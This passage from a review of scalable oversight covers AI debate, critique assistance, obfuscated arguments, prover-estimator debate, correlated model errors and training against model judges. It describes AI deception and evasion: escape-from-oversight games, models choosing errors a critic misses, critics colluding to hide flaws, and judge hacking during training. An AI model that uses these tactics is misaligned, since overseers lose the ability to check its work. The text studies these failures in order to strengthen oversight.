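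Weaker judges may need a rebuttal as well as a critique. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with model judges, compared showing the judge an answer alone, an answer with a critique, and an answer with a critique and a rebuttal. With a deliberately weakened judge, accuracy was highest with the rebuttal and lowest with the answer alone. Khan and colleagues found that weak model judges became less accurate in longer debates, but the two results may not conflict, because only the 2026 study trained its debaters during the experiment.

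### When both debaters outclass the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight works as the gap between the overseer and the AI grows. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight. In the debate game, the judge was the Guard and the debaters the Houdinis. The other games involved finding the hidden culprit in the party game Mafia, spotting a backdoor in a program, and preventing an AI's escape in a simulated crisis.

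Engels and colleagues compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability, as measured by user votes on Chatbot Arena. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at producing wrong verdicts. Engels and colleagues regard this as promising. They expected the flat result for debaters because greater ability on one side of a debate tends to offset greater ability on the other. The result therefore doesn't show that a judge could reach the right verdict when a strong debater argues the wrong side against a weak opponent.

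They then estimated how likely oversight was to succeed against an AI 400 points more capable than the original overseer. The overseer could work through a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. The whole chain fails if any step does, so a chain of two steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 64% of the time.

| Game (all players were models) | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
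|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Success generally fell as the gap widened. Debate has by far the highest success rate in the table, but a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. At this gap, debate is therefore estimated to improve on guessing by less than two percentage points. This estimate is also an extrapolation, because the most and least capable models in the study were only 274 points apart.

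## Can a false argument hide its flaw from critic and judge alike?

A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose error neither the opponent nor the judge can find, even when both debaters know that the conclusion is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called this an obfuscated argument, after its authors saw the problem in debates between people. Every step can be clear and politely argued, so the problem doesn't depend on the misleading rhetoric described in the previous section. Researchers have since designed two sets of debate rules that avoid it in theory. One makes a debater write out the whole argument, and the other rewards the critic for stating its uncertainty honestly. Both rely on human judges to answer the last, simple question correctly.

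### A flaw that neither side can locate

The honest side wins the prime-counting debate described earlier only because it can tell which half of the range has the false count. Suppose instead that the debate is about whether a very large number is prime, and the number is actually the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. If the opponent guesses and the dishonest debater keeps splitting, the dispute will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, and the judge will conclude that the dishonest debater was right.

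Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work in practice. The honest side could probably explain that errors in a primality test are much easier to find than factors, so failing to find a factor means little. Barnes and Christiano are more worried about a general method that works in ordinary language. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and supports each of those statements in the same way.

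In pure logic, a debater can defend a false statement *F* by picking a statement *A* that is 50% likely to be true and asserting both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these is false, and even the debater doesn't know which. Splitting both again gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each more than 99% likely to be true.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano had human debaters argue about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, before human judges. They recruited the judges online and accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The judges were therefore careful readers who couldn't solve the problems themselves.

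By then, the researchers had changed the rules several times to stop simpler tricks. Dishonest debaters had dodged questions, so each side now had to state separate claims and objections, and the debate moved to one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters had also made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers added cross-examination. When an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater that the opponent can question later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has since moved to. The debater must therefore settle the details in advance, which exposes the weak point, or risk contradicting itself. Human debaters can't be copied, so one substitute was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question.

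Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a copy of the debater can't reveal a flaw that the debater hasn't found. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they studied. Checking every step seemed to be the only way to find the mistake.

Honest arguments looked much like false ones. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, an honest argument already had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. At the end of the branches, the two sides often barely disagreed. In the largest dispute, one was almost 100% sure of a claim and the other 96%. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask. They don't report how often judges accepted these arguments, so the debates show that the problem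 exists, but not how common it is.

### One false step in a hundred

Suppose an AI's argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and one is false. Each step looks 99% likely to be sound to the critic. The critic can challenge only one step, and the human rater always judges the challenged step correctly. Because the critic can't tell where the flaw is, it has to pick at random and misses the flaw 99 times in 100. The rater then checks a sound step, finds nothing wrong and approves a wrong answer.

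The benefit of challenges grows only in proportion to their number. The table assumes that half the arguments are sound and that the rater approves an argument unless a checked step turns out to be false.

| Steps checked, of 100 | Wrong arguments approved | Rater's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 75% |
| 90 | 10% | 95% |

The critic could instead tell the rater that each step looks fine but that one of them must be wrong. That would be true here, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. If raters act on such doubts, they will reject sound arguments along with flawed ones, and if they ignore them, they will approve almost everything. Checking one step hardly helps a rater tell the two cases apart. A rater who starts out 50% sure that the argument has a flaw, and then finds one randomly chosen step to be sound, should still be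 49.7% sure.

An honest critic may have good reasons for being sure, such as experience with many similar problems, but be unable to explain them to someone without that experience. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can prove to a layperson step by step.

Random checks work much better when an argument's conclusion can hold despite a few errors. If the conclusion fails only when at least 20 of the 100 steps are false, ten random checks will find a false step in about 90% of the failed arguments. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to fail only after many errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

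### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, the critic gets to search the complete argument:

1. One AI gives an answer and writes out the full argument for it, in steps that a person could check.
2. The other AI reads the argument and names a step that it says is wrong.
3. A human judges that step alone, and the verdict decides the debate.

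"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that if people could confirm an answer by checking a complete argument for it, the honest side in a debate can win with little more work than going through that argument once. The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. For example, a person might judge one sentence of a contract instead of reading all of it.

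The proof assumes that each AI can accurately predict what a person would say about any step. In the 100-step example, the critic can't do this for the false step, which looks just like the others. Under these rules, the first AI would have to break its steps down further, until a critic could recognize the false one. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can check may be far too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

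People also disagree with one another, so a second version of the rules uses probabilities. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree the study has a clear flaw. If the other AI objects, many human raters judge the study. The first AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

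This version requires the argument to be stable. If the probability of a "yes" from the human shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K* points, for some fixed *K*. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². When a conclusion depends on every step, *K* can be about as large as the number of steps, so the method saves no human effort. Even if *K* stays at 1 as arguments get longer, the published rules require about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step, though the proof concerns how the number grows, not how small it could be in practice.

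### Rewarding honest doubt

The second proposal lets a critic win without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two AIs different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a claim, says whether the estimate is too low or too high, and splits that claim in turn.
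4. At the last level, a human judges the remaining claim. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

The prover also receives smaller rewards along the way when it shows that the estimator's probability for a claim is inconsistent with its probabilities for the claim's parts.

Applying the last step to the 100-step argument shows why hiding a flaw no longer benefits the prover. The estimator gives every step a 99% probability of being true. The prover, which can't locate the flaw either, picks a step and says the estimate is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the step is true and the prover gains 0.01. In the other case it is false and the prover loses 0.99, so the average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. The estimator needs only well-calibrated probabilities and never has to find the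 error. In practice, the prover would have to split its argument into a few claims at a time, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split.

A dishonest estimator could try to discredit a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every step. The rules protect the prover only if small doubts about the claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of changing.

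Suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and an argument concludes that most studies support it. This argument has a *ρ* of 4, so a 1% doubt about every study creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. The estimator can cast serious doubt on the conclusion only by being badly wrong about some of the studies, and the prover can pick one of those and win a large reward. The 100-step argument, where every step must hold, has a *ρ* of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step is compatible with the conclusion being certainly false.

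Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns at least a guaranteed minimum on average, whatever the estimator does, if its argument is stable and it has the answer to every claim it might have to defend. They also prove that for any prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward roughly in proportion to how often its answers are right, without needing vastly more computation than the prover. To earn the highest reward, a prover therefore has to answer almost all questions correctly. The guarantee covers the average over many debates, so the human verdict can still be misleading in any one of them.

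The second result doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover gains little from a fragile argument even when nobody can find the flaw. But a correct argument that is equally fragile also fails, and this could happen to a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The rules lower a rater's false positive rate but also reject some right answers.

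This proof is still far from a working system. It shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, and developers who had those wouldn't need the debate. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator without them. A later version of the paper changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether a second AI is needed. They object that debate assumes two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful, which developers may not be able to arrange. They prove that a person can check a single AI's work with a few human judgements if the result would still hold with a small share of wrong answers. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every task. Some results depend on every answer being right, so the arguments for them are fragile and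 hard to check with either one AI or two.

### When the human judge is wrong

Both debate proofs treat the human's answer to the last question as the truth. They allow for random variation in people's answers, but not for a mistaken belief that people share. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could still work if people answered some kinds of question wrongly. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That removes random errors but not misconceptions that most people share, and a debater trained to win has a reason to steer the dispute towards one of these. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

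Researchers disagree about whether people can manage the larger task of aligning AI far more capable than themselves. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety, and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and both papers by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference called ILIAD III. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky saying that this task was probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicated strong disagreement. Their dispute was about the whole problem, and reliable human judges are only one part of it. Irving's optimism doesn't depend on judges already being reliable, since the 2025 paper lists systematic errors in human input among the problems still to solve. But the proofs can't be used to answer a pessimist about human judges, because they assume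 good human answers.

### What a single critique is worth

A critique that names a specific flaw gives the rater something to check. When a critic finds no flaw, the rater needs to know how often it catches flaws that exist. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong and the critic raises no false alarms. If the critic catches half of the wrong answers, finding no flaw lowers the chance of an error from 30% to about 18%. If it catches one in 100, the chance stays at about 30%. Developers could estimate the catch rate by planting flaws, but only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

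The rater can also ask for evidence that makes the argument less fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a code reviewer who can't find a bug can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. Several tests that each support the program give the rater more to rely on than a long argument in which every step must be correct. If no such evidence is available, withholding approval will leave some right answers unapproved, but it avoids rewarding a model for arguments that nobody can check.

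It is unclear how often current AI models produce obfuscated arguments. The debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments were people. Irving wrote in a later forum comment that subsequent oversight experiments, with or without debate, had been too weak to detect the problem. If he is right, it is little reassurance that those experiments didn't find such arguments. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to reveal the problem. The hard-to-read programs that Wen and colleagues' human raters wrongly accepted are close to being obfuscated arguments. But a fuller set of tests exposed their errors, so a critic able to run those tests could have shown the rater exactly which inputs failed.

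## Does it matter whether the output is deceptive or honestly mistaken?

A false sentence looks the same to a rater whether the AI lied or made a mistake. Intent still matters because a deceptive model can choose errors that are hard to find, and because the critic might help hide them. But an honest mistake can be just as hard to catch if the critic makes it too, and AI models often make the same mistakes. No published study seems to have compared honest and deliberate errors of equal difficulty, so it is unclear whether intent makes errors harder to detect in any other way.

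### Four cases

In an invented example, an AI tells a rater that a loan contract allows early repayment without a fee, but clause 14 imposes one.

| Case | What happened | What a critique can add | What a debate can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error that the critic can see | The AI misread clause 14, but the critic read it correctly | The location of the error | Little more, unless the AI disputes the critique |
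| Honest error that the critic shares | Both misread clause 14 | Nothing, and possibly false reassurance | A search for contrary evidence, if one side has to oppose the answer |
| Deliberate error, independent critic | The AI read clause 14 correctly and lied | The location of the error, if the critic finds it | A chance to question the AI's account |
| Deliberate error, critic helps to conceal it | Both read clause 14 correctly, and the critic keeps quiet | Nothing, or minor complaints that distract the rater | Nothing, if the debaters cooperate |

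Critique assistance works best when the error is an honest mistake that the critic can detect. The critic can then point to the relevant passage, such as clause 14 of a document, and the rater only has to read that passage.

When the critic shares the error, it raises no objection, which may make the rater trust the answer more. A debate in which each AI chooses its own answer doesn't help either, because the two agree. If the rules assign one AI to oppose the answer, it has to look for evidence against something it believes, and it may come across clause 14. Assigning sides can therefore help here, but it also makes consultancy a weak baseline and leads the opponent to attack correct answers.

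A deceptive model facing an independent critic can pick the kind of error the critic is worst at finding. Suppose the critic catches 90% of misstatements and 40% of omissions. If four-fifths of a model's honest errors are misstatements and the rest are omissions, the critic catches 80% of them. If a deceptive model uses only omissions, the critic catches 40%.

Debate between copies of one model is better suited to catching lies than mistakes the copies share. When a model lies, it can tell that its answer is false. A second copy could tell too, and could expose the lie if it were arguing to win a debate. If the first copy is honestly mistaken, the second would probably be mistaken as well. But a debater that can tell an answer is false may still be unable to show where the argument fails, as with obfuscated arguments.

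The evidence on independent critics is mixed. The AI warden described earlier protected people from a more capable AI with a hidden goal. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) used models as judges and found that debate was little or no better than a single judge at spotting sabotaged research.

The worst case is a critic that helps conceal the error. It can list real but trivial faults, which makes it look careful and uses up the rater's time. Testing the critic with planted flaws might not reveal the problem, because a critic that can tell planted flaws from the other model's could report only the planted ones. Debate is supposed to prevent such cooperation by making one side lose whenever the other wins, but this works only if both debaters try to win. Otherwise the rater needs a check that neither AI controls, such as reading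 the contract or running the program. No experiment with human raters seems to have tested a critic that deliberately protects another model.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can fail to mention a flaw it has detected without being deceptive. Saunders and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing a model's ability to write an answer, tell a good answer from a bad one, and state what is wrong with an answer. They trained a single model for all three tasks so that any information about a mistake available to it when writing would also be available when critiquing.

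For each question, the model wrote two answers. The researchers then compared three ways of choosing between them:

- Generation: take one of the answers at random.
- Discrimination: take the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- Critique: have the model criticize each answer, have a person judge whether the criticisms are valid and how serious they are, and take the answer with the less serious flaw.

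People rated the quality of the chosen summaries. For artificial tasks such as addition, a program judged both the answers and the critiques. If the model picks better answers by discrimination than by critique, it can recognize bad answers without being able to explain to a person why they are bad.

Both discrimination and critique did better than random choice, except on tasks that the model couldn't do at all. Discrimination did better than critique on summaries and on a logic puzzle in which the model had to make every clause of a formula true, but worse on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

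Critique had an advantage in this comparison because a person or program checked each criticism. The model could guess at a flaw and let the checker reject bad guesses, but no one checked its ratings this way. Despite this advantage, critique still fell behind discrimination on summaries. Showing people eight critiques per answer instead of one improved the results, but they still seemed to fall short.

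Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though flaws in those summaries were harder to find. But they also got better at detecting flaws in summaries, so their ability to explain flaws in critiques still lagged behind their ability to detect them by about the same amount.

Self-critique is limited when a model can tell that an answer is bad but can't name the flaw, because a rater can check only what the critic states. If a model recognizes 80% of its bad answers but can name the flaw in only 50%, its critiques won't explain the 30% it recognizes as bad but can't explain. Training on the rater's verdicts would then reward answers with unstated flaws.

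An unexplained rating may also rest on a clue that would not convince a rater. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their model might have recognized a writer's style and learned that this person's summaries tended to be poor. It could then predict a flaw without knowing what the flaw was. Similarly, people can tell a cat from a dog in a photo but struggle to explain how.

A developer could still use such ratings by sending an answer to a more careful rater when a model rates it as probably flawed but gives no convincing criticism. The rater would know that the answer is suspect, but not what the flaw might be. The 2026 paper *Judging Is Not Enumerating* describes a related gap, in which models are better at judging a particular item than at listing all the acceptable ones, and compares it to the difference between recognition and recall. By analogy, asking a critic about specific possible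 flaws might reveal some that an open request for criticism misses.

### Models that go easy on their own answers

Newer experiments test whether a model misses errors in its own work because it can't recognize them or because it doesn't look for them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 open models solutions that contained an error, placing the same error once in the user's message and once in the model's own unfinished reply. If a model corrects the error only when it comes from the user, lack of knowledge can't explain why it misses the error in its own reply.

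Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate on the model's "own" errors) / (success rate on the user's errors)

A model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The 14 models averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so not stopping to check caused much of the failure.

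The main test did not use reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tsui found that ordinary training examples rarely contain words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a correction, while examples written by reasoning models contain many. The blind spot is therefore probably smaller in today's reasoning models.

But when Tsui selected errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct in their own answers, then presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Experiments with inserted errors may therefore greatly overstate how well a model can catch its own errors when they are presented as someone else's.

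*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also found that models rated identical outputs as more correct and less harmful when the outputs were presented as the models' own. The bias raised their ratings of incorrect code in particular, and giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce it. This leniency could look like deliberate concealment to a rater, but the results can be explained without assuming that the model has a motive. A simple precaution is to have a fresh copy of the model critique the answer without telling it who wrote it.

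A model can also critique its own work poorly because its errors are hard to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked each step of solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors when checking its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may simply have been harder to find. The study also found that weaker models' errors are easier to catch.

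None of these three studies measured whether human raters reached better verdicts. They show when an AI critic is likely to miss an error, but a person reading the same answer might still notice it.

### Errors that models share

Using a different model as the critic helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is misleading, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure therefore removes the agreement expected by chance:

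similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, if two models are each right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 94%, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Both are then wrong on 7% of the questions, so a critic with the second model's beliefs would share 70% of the first model's errors. For questions with more than two options, the researchers' full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how confident it is.

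Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation arises because more accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

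In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A rater who relied on this judge would have preferred the less accurate model.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. On questions with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. One pair of closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time.

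Voting among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Debate might let a model with the right answer explain it instead of being outvoted, though some of the lone right answers were probably luck, since 15 models were answering multiple-choice questions.

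### A different critic or a better one?

A critic from another company may seem the obvious way to avoid shared errors, but a more accurate critic can help more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. If one model accepts a share *p*₁ of the false claims and another accepts a share *p*₂, the share that both accept is

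*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The table uses invented error rates. The first two correlations, 0.36 and 0.26, are the researchers' averages for pairs from the same model family and from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity.

| Change | False claims the first model accepts | False claims the critic accepts | Error correlation | False claims both accept |
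|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| Critic from another family | 30% | 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| More accurate critic | 30% | 20% | 0.36 | 12.6% |
| Both more accurate but more alike | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 5.5% |

The last row shows why two models' mistakes can become more similar without the models sharing more mistakes in total. Both models accept far fewer false claims than at the starting point. But the critic still shares 55% of the first model's errors, as it did before, so it catches the same proportion of the remaining errors.

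In the data, choosing a critic from another model family made little difference. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on the companies' names. The models judged fixed claims separately and did not criticize each other's answers, so these figures may not apply exactly to critique assistance.

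Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that models share some errors. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But a model that accepts only the false claim is consistent, so the check misses its error. A rater can use the same check to expose a confused model, but a carefully deceptive model would keep its answers consistent.

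### Are deceptive explanations more convincing?

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether deceptive AI explanations change people's beliefs more than honest ones do. Each of the 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI then labeled each headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation.

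GPT-3, an older model, wrote the explanations by completing sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". For one false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", the deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour. The researchers selected one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. The two sets did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

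| Effect on human participants | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| How much more deceptive explanations changed ratings than honest ones did | 0.40 points | 0.29 points |
| Effect of a wrong label alone on belief in the headline | −1.72 points | +0.71 points |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | −0.72 points | +0.32 points |

The first row doesn't establish that the deceptive explanations were better written or argued, because people who already lean towards the truth have more room to move away from it. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation but lower it by three after a deceptive one. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

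The last row is better evidence that deceptive explanations persuade people, because it compares wrong labels with and without an explanation. The explanation made people more likely to believe false headlines and to doubt true ones. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation's premises didn't support its conclusion. A critic could therefore help by pointing out a gap in the reasoning, even if it can't disprove the facts. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not clearly better protected.

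An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also tested trivia. In one published example, it labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so at least one "deceptive" explanation was correct. That error doesn't affect the figures for news headlines.

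Danry and colleagues did not test whether a model's intent changes its effect on people. They had GPT-3 defend labels that someone else had chosen, and they included no comparable explanations that were wrong by accident. Participants also had no critic to help them. The results show that AI can make a false label more convincing by explaining it, which would be a problem whether the explanation was deceptive or honestly mistaken.

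### What stand-ins for deception leave out

Researchers can't easily study a model that deceives people on its own initiative, so they use substitutes. Each reproduces part of the behaviour.

| Substitute | Part of deception it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Choosing an error that is hard to find | An AI that chooses the error itself and defends it |
| Assigned advocacy | Defending a wrong answer against questions or an opponent | The decision about when to deceive |
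| Prompted deception | Producing misleading text or pursuing a hidden goal | A goal that the AI has without instructions, and attempts to hide that goal from its developers |

The people who planted flaws in summaries and code tried to make them hard for other people to find, but a model might choose errors that only a particular AI critic would miss. It would know more about that critic's weaknesses if both were copies of the same model. Results on planted flaws are therefore weak evidence of how well a critic would catch errors chosen by a model with the same knowledge, and they don't test whether the critic would cooperate with that model in hiding them.

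When a model is assigned a wrong answer to defend, it produces a misleading argument. But judges usually know that the answer may be wrong, so they have good reason to be suspicious. A model that is almost always honest could instead build trust and deceive them only when it mattered.

False alarms matter more when deception is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a critic that catches 80% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise about 50 false alarms and at most one correct warning for every 1,000 answers. The same critic would look excellent in an experiment where half the answers are wrong, because most of its warnings would be correct.

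Prompted deception is closer to unprompted deception when the prompt gives the AI a goal and lets it choose the tactics, as in the warden experiment. Danry and colleagues' prompts left GPT-3 much less choice. Even when the goal is hidden, the instruction specifies whom to mislead and why. A model trained to be honest may also follow such an instruction only partly, so the experiment could make deception look easier to catch than it would be if unprompted.

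Models can produce unintended sophistry without being instructed to mislead, but studying it doesn't directly test deliberate deception, because the model may not know that its answers are wrong.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies above compares honest and deliberate errors that are equally hard to find, so none can show whether intent itself affects detection. Saunders and colleagues included both honest and misleading summaries by people, but asked for hard-to-find flaws only in the misleading ones. In McAleese and colleagues' study, the inserted bugs were harder to find than the natural ones. Tsui kept the error the same and changed who appeared to have made it, but did not vary whether it was deliberate.

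Without such a match, a lower detection rate for deliberate errors may only mean that those errors are harder to find. In the example, the critic caught 90% of misstatements and 40% of omissions, whichever model made them. It caught half as many of the deceptive model's errors as of the honest model's only because the deceptive model chose omissions more often.

A deceptive model's ability to choose errors that are hard to catch is still a real danger, so developers shouldn't adjust for difficulty when they estimate how much harm the model could do, but they should when deciding what to fix. If deliberate errors are harder to catch only because they are omissions, the critic needs to get better at finding omissions. If they are still harder to catch than honest mistakes of the same kind, researchers would have to look for another cause, such as the model's answers to follow-up questions or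 a critic that is helping the model.

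## What happens when models are trained to win over an assisted judge?

Training can undo the help a critic or an opposing debater gives, because it changes the answers and arguments the judge sees. In the fullest experiment so far, an AI judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer when researchers trained a critic alongside the question-answering model. But the critic also learned to win by bluster, and training failed unless researchers limited the length of its critiques.

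The judges in all the training experiments below were models. No published study seems to have trained an answering model on the verdicts of people assisted by a critique or a debate. The two closest are by Wen and colleagues, who trained models and then had people judge the answers without assistance, and by McAleese and colleagues, who trained CriticGPT on people's rankings of critiques but did not train the model that wrote the programs it critiqued.

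### Why tests on fixed answers can mislead

Training can push a model towards the kinds of error that its critic misses, even if the model has no intent to deceive. Suppose wrong answers come in ten equally common kinds, and the judge, with the critic's help, approves 10% of the answers of nine kinds and 90% of the tenth. A test on a fixed set of these answers gives a false positive rate of 18%. But training rewards the tenth kind nine times as often as any other, so the model produces more and more of it. If all its remaining errors are of that kind, the false positive rate rises to 90%, although neither the critic nor the judge has changed.

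Training the critic as well could solve this, if the critic learns to spot the tenth kind. But a critic that is rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer also gains by persuading the judge to reject right answers. So either player can resort to judge hacking, which means winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps when the critic outperforms the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Their models had not been trained this way, though, and such training could change both conditions.

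In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an early test in which researchers trained debaters to win arguments about QuALITY questions, and the judge became more accurate. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had first trained on the human verdicts from Michael and colleagues' debates and consultancies. The ordinary version was overconfident. It agreed with a single consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant was trained, although the consultant was right only half the time. The researchers assigned the answers that the debaters argued for, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on verdicts makes a model's own answers more accurate.

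### Training a solver and its critic together

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, measured the model's own answers. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but uses an AI's verdicts in place of people's. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they left unchanged. The judge on its own solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

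Each debate had four steps:

1. The solver writes out a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. With six votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

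One model played both roles under different instructions. It could reason privately before writing, but the judge and the other player saw only the finished text. In the comparison condition, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In both conditions, the researchers used the true answers to measure the results but not to set the rewards. In a third condition, they used the true answers for the rewards too.

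To detect judge hacking, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information:

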